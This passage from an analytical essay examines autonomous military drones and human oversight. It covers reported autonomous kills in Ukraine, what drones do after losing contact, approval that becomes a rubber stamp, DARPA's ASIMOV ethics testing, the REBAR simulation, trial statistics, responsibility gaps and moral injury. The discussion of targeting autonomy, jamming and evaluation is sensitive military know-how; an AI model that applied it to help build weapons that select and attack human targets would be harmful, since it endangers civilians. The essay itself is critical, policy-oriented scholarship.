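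Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Glavcom places it two years ago but also during Ukraine's counteroffensive, which would fit 2023 better. McAuliffe points to reports that the drones were preprogrammed, so they may not have selected their targets at all. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." If he is right, the only limit was the edge of the area, and a wounded or surrendering man would have had no protection.

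Ukraine has acknowledged one comparable weapon. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that in occupied Crimea, Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone, according to McAuliffe.

### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

Investigators have published more about the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times report on their findings. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so they could view its stored pictures of the terrain and read the code showing what it had learned to attack.

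A missing antenna proves only that nobody was steering. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia tests a new AI weapon. There are first victims") points out that a drone without one could be following a fixed route. The code is therefore the stronger evidence. The evidence is still incomplete, because reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and the article doesn't show the one that killed the three people. In Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, calls this the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) omits that condition.

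Meduza calls the drone fully autonomous, which Sparrow doubts. McAuliffe considers its targeting less comprehensive than the V2U's.

The drone failed to get around a building beside the station and exploded there, before reaching the propane tanks. The deaths may therefore have resulted less from the software's choice of object than from an ordinary flying error in an attack that people had aimed at a petrol station. A pilot with a live picture might have pulled up, or might have flown on into the tanks and killed more people.

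Residents have since hung slanting plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide their shape from the drones' software, according to the Slovenian article *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* ("AI chose the target itself, three dead"). They can do little else, because there is no operator to notice them and change course.

### Ground robots with people still in control

The Cipher Brief reported that in late 2025 Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while operators controlled them from safe locations. Soldiers reloaded the robots every 48 hours. The operation shows that an army can take its soldiers out of danger without handing the decision to fire to a machine. But the task was easier than a strike 20 kilometres away, because a robot guarding a trench barely moves and its crew can learn where the signal is good.

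Attacking is harder. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated an assault by 28 ground robots.

### What a machine can do after losing contact

A ground robot that loses its link can stop and hold its fire. The moral case for stopping is strong, because the robot makes no decision that people have not made. But stopping can cause harm. If the robot is guarding a trench, the soldiers behind it lose their protection, and if it is carrying a wounded man, he may die. An enemy may also capture its loaded weapon. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and then it has to come down.

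Returning home is usually best for an unarmed drone, and for an armed one whose supervisor has not yet approved a target. The army keeps the drone and can try again. The drone may not find its way if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, although some drones can navigate by comparing camera pictures with stored maps. A returning drone could lead the enemy to its crew, and a one-way attack drone may not have enough battery to get back.

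The main military objection is that anyone with a jammer could then send every attacker home. At the quarry, this would delay a strike on parked trucks, which the army can accept, but a brigade under assault may lose its position.

**The machine can continue towards a target that a person has confirmed.** *Target lock*, the function Mex used, does this. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. This also has some moral value, because some of the drones that fail may come down with their explosives where nobody intended. At a success rate of 15%, between five and six drones fail for every one that succeeds, while at 75%, one fails for every three that succeed. However, CSIS adds that precision is not very high and that crews expect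 a hit within a "reasonable radius", which may be reasonable in an empty field but include someone's home in a town.

The value of the confirmation depends mainly on how long the drone flies afterwards. One Ukrainian module guides a drone over the last 500 metres, which takes 20 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 metres per second. Developers are testing a method that could extend target lock to 100 kilometres or more, which is over an hour's flight at the same speed. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a trial in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car and passed the pictures to an attack drone, which used them to find the car.

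The earlier Harpy example used an invented figure, a 2% chance that civilians arrive in any ten minutes. At that rate, the chance that they arrive during the flight rises from about 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 8. In the trial, light rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and it strayed off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. The operators let it fly on, which was fine for a test. Over a real town, those 20 minutes would have made the pictures even more out of date.

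This option also fails if the link drops too early. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* notes that a pilot still has to fly the drone to a suitable point before the automatic attack can begin. A drone that loses contact before then has no confirmed target and needs another instruction.

A machine that loses contact may be allowed to continue within limits, choosing targets itself inside a set area, time window or target category. This appeals to militaries because jamming a link that the drone doesn't use achieves nothing. The moral case is strongest for interceptors. Ukraine's Octopus is designed to destroy incoming attack drones without a person approving each interception, and The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. The targets carry no people, though debris still falls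 on whoever is below.

The case is much weaker for attacks on the ground. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a human but not a soldier from a civilian. Recognition software has probably improved since then, but a small drone can carry only limited computing power. Errors can also build up over a long flight. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might go wrong on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. Geographic limits work only if the drone knows where it is, and a target category such as "propane tanks" does not account for who is standing beside them.

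An army doesn't have to pick one of these for the whole mission. For the quarry strike, the army could order the drone to return if it loses contact before the supervisor approves the strike. After approval, the drone could continue without contact for up to 20 seconds, but would turn away if it detected anyone within 200 metres of the trucks. The army would have to work out the last point at which the drone would still have enough height and speed to turn away safely.

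Whatever the army chooses, losing contact should never allow a machine to attack something it could not have attacked with the link working. Otherwise, a broken antenna or an enemy with a jammer could turn a drone that needs approval into an autonomous weapon. Some attacks will fail as a result, and commanders who can't accept that have a good reason to spend more on cables and relays.

### Approval in name only

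Ukraine officially holds that a human must make any decision to strike. Russian officials also speak of human control, but according to McAuliffe they mean the ability to alter or deactivate a system or limit its targets, and they do not stress that a person must verify each target. No one can alter or deactivate a drone in flight if it has no receiver, so even by this looser standard, human control would depend entirely on the limits people set before launch.

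The Cipher Brief argues that approval can become a formality even where the links work. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets, but The Cipher Brief asks when exhausted analysts start to approve recommendations they can't properly check.

The detection figure can't show whether approval in Ukraine has become a formality. It works out at one detection every 50 seconds, day and night, which would be too many for a single analyst to review properly. But with 20 analysts on duty at all times, each would have about 17 minutes per detection, and many detections presumably never lead to an attack. Judging whether approval is still meaningful would require knowing how many reviewers there are, how long they spend on each target and how often they reject one. The worry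 is reasonable, because The Cipher Brief says that rubber-stamping has already occurred in other conflicts, including Gaza.

Adding analysts helps with a long list of targets, but not with an interceptor that must fire within a fraction of a second. The Cipher Brief recommends instead that armies state, for each kind of mission, where people decide and where they don't, and keep individual approval for slower decisions with high stakes. This is more honest than requiring an approval that nobody has time to consider. The danger is that armies will use "too fast for people" to excuse attacks that were fast only because they had set them up that way. Defenders can't control how quickly incoming drones arrive, but an attack on a petrol station can wait for a person to decide.

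An operator's approval can also mean less when contact is lost. A pilot who marks a blurred shape at two kilometres and then loses the picture has approved an attack on whatever the shape turns out to be. In a test that WhoWhatWhy watched near Kyiv, the drone had locked onto an old Lada and was diving at it when the operator took over and aborted just before impact. If jamming had cut the link during the dive, the operator could not have reversed the decision to attack.

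### What reports from the front can establish

Most of these reports come from people with a stake in what they report. Ukrainian officials want to expose Russian weapons, and companies want to sell their own. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. But some sources also have reasons to keep quiet. Kokhanovskyy, for example, described a kind of attack that his own government forbids.

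Wreckage is harder to exaggerate, and it can show whether a drone had a receiver, which computer it carried and, if investigators can read the memory, what its software was trained to recognise. It is weaker evidence of what happened on a particular flight. Investigators learned a lot from the unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) goes too far in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* by writing that it becomes impossible to verify what drones saw or targeted when they fly without a link under jamming. But an explosion can destroy a drone's computer, and an army that expects its drones to be captured can encrypt their computers.

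The success rates count strikes that reached their targets but leave out bystanders. Even the hits can be doubtful. According to The Christian Science Monitor, an executive at NORDA Dynamics, which makes targeting software, said that strikes could not always be visually confirmed. If a drone that could not recognise surrender struck a surrendering soldier, the strike would count as a success.

The reports also do not give how often a supervisor called off an attack because a family had appeared, or would have done so if the link had held. Crews could record the attacks that were called off. Identifying those a supervisor would have called off would require comparing the drone's camera footage from after the link failed with what the supervisor last knew, and a one-way drone usually destroys that footage when it hits.

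## Testing whether the guidance works

War reports rarely show which strikes a supervisor would have called off if one had been watching, so an army has to stage such cases before it relies on a drone. For the quarry mission, it could simulate the flight many times, have the tractor stop beside the trucks in some runs, and count how often the families survive. A moral risk analysis would suggest other cases to stage, such as the guard who surrenders.

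The army could not tell from that count what to fix. The drone may have missed the families, or the supervisor may have seen them and misjudged what they were doing. The army therefore has to test the drone's conduct and the supervisor's judgment separately, then together, because a good drone and a good supervisor can still work badly as a team. For instance, the supervisor may trust the drone too much and miss the same families it does.

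### Three measures for a human-machine team

In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for laboratory tests:

- *Experienced control* is how far people feel in control while working with the machine. Researchers find out through questionnaires and interviews.
- *Moral ability* is whether the person making a decision had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to get it right and understand what was morally at stake. For a supervisor, this depends on what the screen shows. For a planner, it depends on how accurately they predicted what the machine would meet.
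- *Values evaluation* is whether the team's conduct matched its members' moral values. Since nobody can observe those values directly, the researchers suggest asking the members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

The results can conflict. A supervisor who approves a strike while looking at a picture that froze a minute earlier may feel fully in control and be content with the decision, so only the test of moral ability would reveal the problem.

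Values evaluation also has a weakness, because a callous crew would approve of its own callous decisions. An earlier TNO paper, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), included a check against this, which compared the team's behaviour with outside rules such as laws or rules of engagement. The 2023 chapter replaces this check with moral ability, but an army would benefit from using both. Van den Bosch and colleagues brought the outside rules back in 2025 but called compliance a weak measure of control, since a team can comply by luck. For example, a drone that never attacks anything because its camera is broken would comply fully.

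### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

TNO tried out its approach in a study for the Dutch defence ministry. The study used a simulated robot resembling Spot, Boston Dynamics' dog-shaped robot. It carried cameras, heat sensors, microphones and loudspeakers but no weapons, because the ministry does not foresee arming such robots. The researchers gave it the abilities they expected real robots to have in about eight years.

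The scenario is set in Maresland, a fictional country where a United Nations mission is trying to restore peace. An explosion has hit a block of flats, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team searches for and rescues victims. Another covertly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second explosion. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. Among other tasks, a robot searches a house, helps to assess casualties and keeps working after losing its network connection.

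Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality while walking on a treadmill. They wanted control without constant requests for approval, and felt less in control when a robot was out of sight. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was an enemy's. Based on these comments, the researchers required the next version to communicate less often and to make clear where the robot was and what it was doing.

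A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop in which they walked through the scenario and mapped the values at stake. They discussed the tension between civilians' safety and their own. One said that if they had wanted to avoid risking their own troops, they might have done better to stay at home. Another would always put care above speed. The soldiers wanted the robots to have only an auxiliary role, and considered human judgment critical for deciding which casualties to treat first. They expected to learn to trust a robot slowly, through training and shared missions, and to lose that trust quickly. They also proposed giving the robot detailed instructions for foreseeable changes of plan.

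This was useful as a design study, because even one soldier can reveal that a display fails to show where the robot is. But eight soldiers are too few to show how often a supervisor would overlook a victim, and the study did not compare different ways of sharing decisions. The soldiers also judged an imagined robot, which may have been more capable than the one an army eventually buys. Nobody at the workshop represented the residents of the flats, although the robots would be entering their homes.

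### What health professionals did with a machine's advice

The 2021 paper compared three ways of sharing decisions. In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues asked seven health professionals to play a doctor during a pandemic. Each had to send 16 simulated patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few beds and patients getting worse while they waited. After a round alone, each professional did three more rounds with software:

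| Role of the software | What the professional could do |
|---|---|
| It gave advice | Make every decision |
| It kept the routine patients and handed over the morally sensitive ones | Decide about their own patients and change the division |
| It decided about every patient, using values the professional had stated earlier | Watch and ask for explanations, but not intervene |

Five of the seven participants ranked the advice arrangement first, mainly because they felt completely in control. Six liked full autonomy least. The group's average rating for feeling responsible for the patients was 4.58 out of 5 with advice and 4.16 when they shared the work. That difference is too small to mean much with so few people, especially since one missed the shared round because of a technical fault. Everyone also did the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

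The professionals took the advice to represent what doctors in general would decide, and many changed their minds when it differed from their own opinion. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. In fact, the advice came from ten people with no medical expertise, who had assessed the patients without any limit on beds. The arrangement that gave professionals the strongest feeling of control therefore also let laypeople's opinions overrule theirs. An army that measured only the feeling of control would have chosen this arrangement.

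A Radboud University thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, tested for this danger directly with a similar task. Participants who received advice from a biased machine without explanations did not resist its bias.

The professionals in van der Waa's study seldom read the software's explanations, although these might have helped them. The explanations could cover the software's confidence, the facts that had influenced it and why it had not chosen another option. This was too much text to read under time pressure. One professional, watching the software decide by itself, said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Yet when asked afterwards, the professionals considered the explanations useful. A questionnaire alone would therefore have overstated how much the explanations helped.

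Testers can avoid this mistake by recording what people do. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes logging which tasks a person hands to a machine, what they inspect and when they take a task back. Someone who delegates a lot but steps in promptly may supervise better than someone who delegates little and checks nothing. For the quarry drone, the log could show whether the supervisor opened the picture before approving the strike, and how long it stayed open.

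Stating their values beforehand did not make the professionals feel in control of the software that used those values. This result seems to count against prior control, on which much of the guidance for a drone depends, but the professionals had much less influence than a commander who spends an afternoon writing orders. The software asked only about age, profession, gender and family. It scored severe cases 3, average cases 2 and mild cases 1, and each answer moved a patient's score up or down by 0.25. Patients needed 2.5 for intensive care and 1.5 for the ward, so no single answer could change a patient's level of care.

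Larger experiments have since had broadly similar results. The 21-person experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues, described earlier, found differences between similar arrangements on all three of its measures of control. Its main purpose was to check that the measures could detect such differences. In the firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues found that people had more moral trust in the machine, and more meaningful control over it, when it handed more decisions to them. These are not exact replications, because the tasks and measures differ. The participants were also very different from a drone crew. Of the 72 people in the firefighting experiment, 68 were under 35, and the researchers had recruited them from their university and personal contacts.

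### How DARPA wants to score autonomous weapons

DARPA is trying to quantify the machine's side of the problem. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out two planned phases of a year each. The programme develops tests for weapons and the software that controls them, but not the weapons or software themselves. The tests are based on two ideas.

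*Ethical difficulty* is how hard a situation makes it to act rightly. Destroying trucks in an empty quarry on a clear day is ethically easy. Smoke, families, a surrendering guard or a change of orders halfway through the flight would make it harder. *Readiness* is how well a system handles a given level of difficulty. DARPA took the idea from the readiness levels that engineers have used for new technology since the 1970s. It wants contractors to assess readiness under the Pentagon's five principles, which are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

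The contractors break each principle down into things a simulator can record, such as whether the drone detected a no-strike zone or evaluated a less harmful option. They also need what DARPA calls *test ports*, which give testers access to the software's intermediate steps. Testers can then distinguish a drone that holds fire because it has detected the families from one that holds fire because it has lost track of the trucks, even though the two look the same from outside.

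DARPA's numerical targets apply to the tests, not to the weapons. *Coverage* is the share of scenarios that a test can measure accurately. A test that can accurately measure 800 of 1,000 scenarios has 80% coverage, which is the first-phase target. *Repeatability* is how stable the scores are when small details change. If 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios get the same score, repeatability is 60%, below the first-phase target of 68%. Both targets rise to 95% in the second phase.

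DARPA's definition of repeatability requires the test to return the correct level, but its worked example checks only whether scores agree with one another. By that measure, a test could meet the repeatability target while being consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low. Checking for correctness would require people to settle what the right score is, which is difficult.

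DARPA (2024) announced in December 2024 that it had awarded seven contracts, to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said nobody knew whether it was possible. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the UNSW project, said international discussion had so far been very general, but his team wants to evaluate particular systems, according to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*.

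Critics noticed that some of the contractors make weapons. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that this sounded like a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Peter Asaro, vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was less surprised, since contractors already decide the ethical terms for their own weapons. A government team is supposed to evaluate the contractors' tests independently. The army would need a similar safeguard later, when somebody runs the tests on a weapon that a contractor wants to sell.

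Asaro also objects that ethics isn't quantitative, because people develop moral character over a lifetime of mistakes. He may be right about character, but testers can count how often a drone marks a target beside a family without measuring the drone's character. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, takes a modest view of the programme, telling The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

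### A drone that recognised bystanders and marked targets anyway

Kitware and its partners have published an early example of such a test in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses ASIMOV's readiness levels and test ports. The researchers wrote simple software for a simulated quadcopter that searches for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and ran it in 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty.

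The drone was good at recognising civilians, enemies and other objects, and it usually accomplished its mission, so it would have passed a test that measured only those two things. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy scenarios. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. Over the quarry, it would probably have recognised the families and marked the trucks anyway.

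This is a good reason to test each step separately, but it is weak evidence about real weapons because the researchers built the drone's software for the demonstration. They also note that a simulation cannot test whether a physical kill switch works or whether an enemy could tamper with the hardware.

Their scoring method needs care. Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100. If the drone passes, the check earns that number, and if it fails, the check earns nothing and drops out. The drone's score for a group of checks is the lowest number among those it passed, and a separate *confidence* figure gives the share it passed. In their example, the checks have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50:

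| Run | Checks passed | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | All except the easiest | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

Failing the easiest check raised the drone's score from 30 to 50. The confidence figure reveals the failure, but a busy commander may remember only the score. It would be safer to give no score to a drone that fails a check on which lives depend.

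The method also rates a scenario by its easiest condition, so dense fog without rain counts as easy. This rule is meant to avoid giving a drone credit for more than it has proved, which is sensible when the drone passes. But when the drone fails, it will be recorded as having failed an easy test, and testers may look for the wrong fault.

### Scores for lawfulness and for doing better than the law

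Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, is working on another approach with Wagner and colleagues at Penn State University and Lockheed Martin. Their paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, combines the ethical difficulty of the mission, the system's capability and its behaviour in simulation. Testers assess the difficulty and the capability before the simulation starts, partly from records of the system's design and earlier tests.

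The result is a number, sometimes followed by letters. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that a military lawyer finds it just lawful enough, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that. The letters mark conduct that goes beyond what the law requires. A drone that scored 1A, for instance, would be barely lawful, but the A would mean that it deliberately tries to reduce civilian harm even where the law would tolerate that harm.

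Separating lawfulness from decency is useful because a commander can then require both. The higher numbers are harder to interpret, because a strike is usually either lawful or not, and it is unclear what "20% more lawful" would mean. If the improvement is fewer civilian deaths, testers could report the number of deaths instead. The paper reuses the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi as its example, and it describes a method without reporting test results.

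Any overall score also depends on the weight given to each part. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose calculating the weights from the simulation's data, since nobody could ask a commander about each of thousands of scenarios. A factor gets less weight if it hardly varies between scenarios. In their example, casualties that are high in every scenario contribute less to the decision and so should have less weight.

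This makes sense for ranking options but not for deciding whether any of them is acceptable. If every way of attacking the trucks would kill all eight people on the tractor, their deaths would hardly affect the ranking, even though they are the reason to reject every option. Akay and colleagues leave the final choice to a human commander and assume the commander has already approved how the simulation measures each kind of harm. The commander would also need to see the expected number of deaths and to have "do not attack" among the options.

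### Matching a machine to a particular person

Principles and laws leave room for disagreement among conscientious people. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether a machine could decide as a chosen human decision-maker would in such cases, and works mainly on medical triage. Suppose a medic is treating a wounded soldier when a second, more badly wounded one arrives. Good medics would disagree about whether to stay with the first patient or move to the second.

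*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a DARPA-funded study, applied this idea to language models. Researchers describe a decision-maker's attributes and instruct the model to decide as that person would. The attributes in *DecisionFlow* (2025), a related study, include fairness, risk aversion, how closely the person follows protocol and how strongly they favour continuing to care for current patients, and each can be high or low. The first medic would be high on continuing care and the second low.

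To test the match, researchers can give the person and the machine the same cases and count how often they agree. The count needs a baseline. If each of 20 cases has two options, a machine choosing at random would agree with the medic in ten on average, so a machine that agrees in 14 has only four more than chance would give. It also matters which six cases they disagreed on.

Even a perfect match shows only that the machine resembles the person, so a machine matched to a reckless commander would pass the test and be reckless. This matters less in triage, because both medics are trying to save lives. For attacks, an army should match a machine to its commander only on choices that the law and the rules of engagement leave open, such as how long to wait for a clearer picture. *DecisionFlow* also uses multiple-choice questions, in which somebody has already noticed the patient and listed the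 options, but most of the problem in the quarry is noticing the families.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose the quarry drone makes 300 independent test flights and never breaks an order. It may still break orders on about 1% of flights, because a drone with that violation rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing all 300 without a violation. Testers who see a perfect record can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean about ten violations in 1,000 missions.

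Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of this limit, except when there are very few trials:

| Independent trials without a violation | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One violation in the 300 flights would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If engineers then changed the software to correct the fault, the testers would have to start counting again, because the earlier flights tested the old software.

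The limit holds only for situations like those in the test. If the quarry was empty on 290 of the flights and families arrived on the other ten, the army has only ten trials with families present, and the drone could still be failing in a quarter of such cases. The flights must also be independent. A simulator can turn ten scenes into 300 by changing the weather and the colour of the tractor, but the extra versions may not trigger a software fault that the original ten didn't. An enemy will look for such faults. Drinkall writes that benchmarks for language models are necessary but cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in real conditions.

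Testing the drone and the supervisor together is much slower. If a tractor appears on every flight, supervisors will soon start watching for one, and the test will no longer measure whether they notice something unexpected. If families appear on only one flight in 20, which is probably still far more often than in service, 300 trials with families require 6,000 flights. At 25 minutes each, that is 2,500 hours in front of a screen. The army also needs many supervisors, because 300 trials with the same two people would mostly show how those two perform.

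Few armies will run slow trials with a supervisor for every mission and every software update. They can run thousands of tests without a supervisor to check that the drone follows its order to hold fire near people, and reserve the slow trials for decisions a person has to make. After that, the evidence has to come from use in the field, including the near misses that crews report.

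## Responsibility and moral injury among supervisors

Suppose the quarry drone passes its tests and then, on its 90th mission, kills all eight people beside the trucks. In this invented case, investigators find four causes. The company that made the drone knew that its camera often missed people in shade, but mentioned this only on page 212 of the manual. The planner who wrote the order to hold fire near people had not read that page. The commander gave the supervisor 15 drones to watch because two colleagues were ill. The supervisor looked at the picture for four seconds and approved the strike.

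If any one of the four had acted differently, the families might have lived, so each can blame the other three. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that AI makes it worse by splitting an attack into small steps, such as collecting data, classifying an object and scoring confidence. Everyone involved can then feel like a technician who contributed one part.

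### Dividing the responsibility

Bain (2026) points out in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* that the Pentagon's AI principles make its personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. This rules out blaming the drone, but it doesn't settle which people are accountable, and the engineers at the company that made the drone are not Pentagon personnel.

Filler argues that responsibility follows authority. Developers are responsible for design limits they could foresee, operators for their judgment in the situation, commanders for authorising the weapon, and states for their laws and institutions. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. She is at fault because she had not built a crew that could act responsibly without her.

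Shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100%. The company's poor warning does not excuse the commander's staffing, and neither excuses a careless supervisor. It is fairer to ask what each party knew and could have changed. The company had years to fix the camera or print the warning on page 1, the commander could have grounded some of the drones that morning, and the supervisor had the least time and knew the least.

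Filler also claims that any gap in accountability comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. That goes too far, because a careful company and army could still miss a fault nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Longo lists four kinds of gap that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision morally, nobody who can explain it to the public, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. An army can close the last three even when nobody deserves blame. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the protocol may owe compensation, so it can pay the relatives without a criminal conviction.

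### The person nearest the machine

Supervisors often take the blame for a system's failure even when they had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the system, at the operator's expense.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and a misleading reading made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. For weeks before the accident, managers had tolerated clogging in the pipes rather than stop the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic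 problems, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but argues that other people had determined what they could see and do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in explanations of the Chernobyl disaster and the crash of Air France Flight 447. It warns that a nurse could be blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's bad advice. A drone supervisor who has just had a late handover, or who has to judge five alerts in a minute, is in the same position.

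Some supervisors do deserve blame, for instance one who had a clear picture and two free minutes but approved the strike without looking. An experiment with a simulated delivery drone suggests that how responsible supervisors feel is a poor guide to whether they deserve blame. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people each dealt with ten emergencies. Software left them all six possible actions or only four, two or one of them, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash.

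People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. People with two available actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone. At the quarry, rejecting the strike would save the families, so even a single "no" button gives the supervisor a real choice, provided the picture is clear enough for the supervisor to decide whether to use it.

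Faas and colleagues warn that designers may offer choices that only look real. A supervisor with two buttons and no time to think might feel fully responsible for a decision that other people had effectively made.

### What a log can show

Filler makes a good case for logs. People under stress often cannot explain their decisions, whereas a machine can record the information it used and the options it rejected. He also distinguishes *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, from *accountability*, the requirement that a person answer for it. A log provides evidence for accountability but cannot replace it.

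How useful the evidence is depends on what the army records. The quarry strike might produce these invented entries:

| What to record | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance in force and who approved it | Hold fire if the drone detects anyone within 200 metres; signed by the commander at 06:10 | Whether the orders covered the case |
| What the machine sensed, and how confidently | Trucks, 97%; no people detected; north side of the quarry in shade | Whether the drone missed the families or misjudged them |
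| What the person was shown | The camera picture, with the trucks outlined in red | Whether the supervisor could have seen the families |
| The time available and other demands on it | 25 seconds, with three other alerts waiting | Whether the supervisor could have checked properly |
| What the person could do and did | Could approve, delay or stop; approved after four seconds | Whether there was a real choice |

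Hurley (2026), in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, would add the sensor's position and the time of each observation to the log. The time would show whether the picture was out of date. The log should also keep the picture as the supervisor saw it, because an investigator viewing a sharper copy on a large screen may not understand how the supervisor could have missed a tractor.

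Even this record, which shows that the picture was on the screen for four seconds, does not show what the supervisor noticed. The drone missed the families, so they are not on its list of detected objects, and investigators would need the original images or witnesses from the town to learn that the families were there. If the software used weights that a commander had set, as Omand proposes, the log could show the weights but not whether they were right.

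A detailed log can shift more blame onto the supervisor, because it records their approval to the second, while the company's decision to put the warning on page 212 may have left no trace. Filler therefore wants armies to be able to trace design compromises, accepted risks and operational shortcuts to particular people. Here, the record should include who accepted the camera's test results and who decided that one person could watch 15 drones. He also calls for logs that are hard to tamper with. Keeping a copy outside the chain of command would help, since the army has an interest in what the log shows.

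### Whether machines would spare soldiers

*Moral injury* is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts that violate one's own moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term after working with Vietnam veterans, and his own definition stresses betrayal by someone in authority. Moral injury involves guilt, shame and alienation, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) typically involves fear and flashbacks, although the two overlap. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* (Griffin, Maguen and colleagues, 2025) reports this association among people in high-stress service occupations, but the association does not prove that moral injury is the cause.

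In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre suggests that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons bore the burden of killing. He does not endorse the weapons for that reason, and thinks someone should bear the moral burden of war. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and argue that sparing soldiers this trauma helps make deploying the weapons an ethical imperative. Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, replies to both in *Conscientious Centaurs*. He gives three reasons why people may become morally entangled with the machines they team with, and so feel responsible for what the machines do.

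One of Alexander's arguments draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that people and their tools form a "collective" when they pursue a goal. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee and a stick together reach a banana. Alexander applies this idea to a Marine and a rifle, and then to an operator and an autonomous weapon. The argument is purely theoretical, and Alexander concedes that it is not unassailable. It also applies equally to a stick and a drone, so it cannot predict which tools will leave people with guilt. Alexander's comparison of the operator to a commander whose Marine commits a crime is more convincing, because commanders do feel responsible for people they could not control at that moment.

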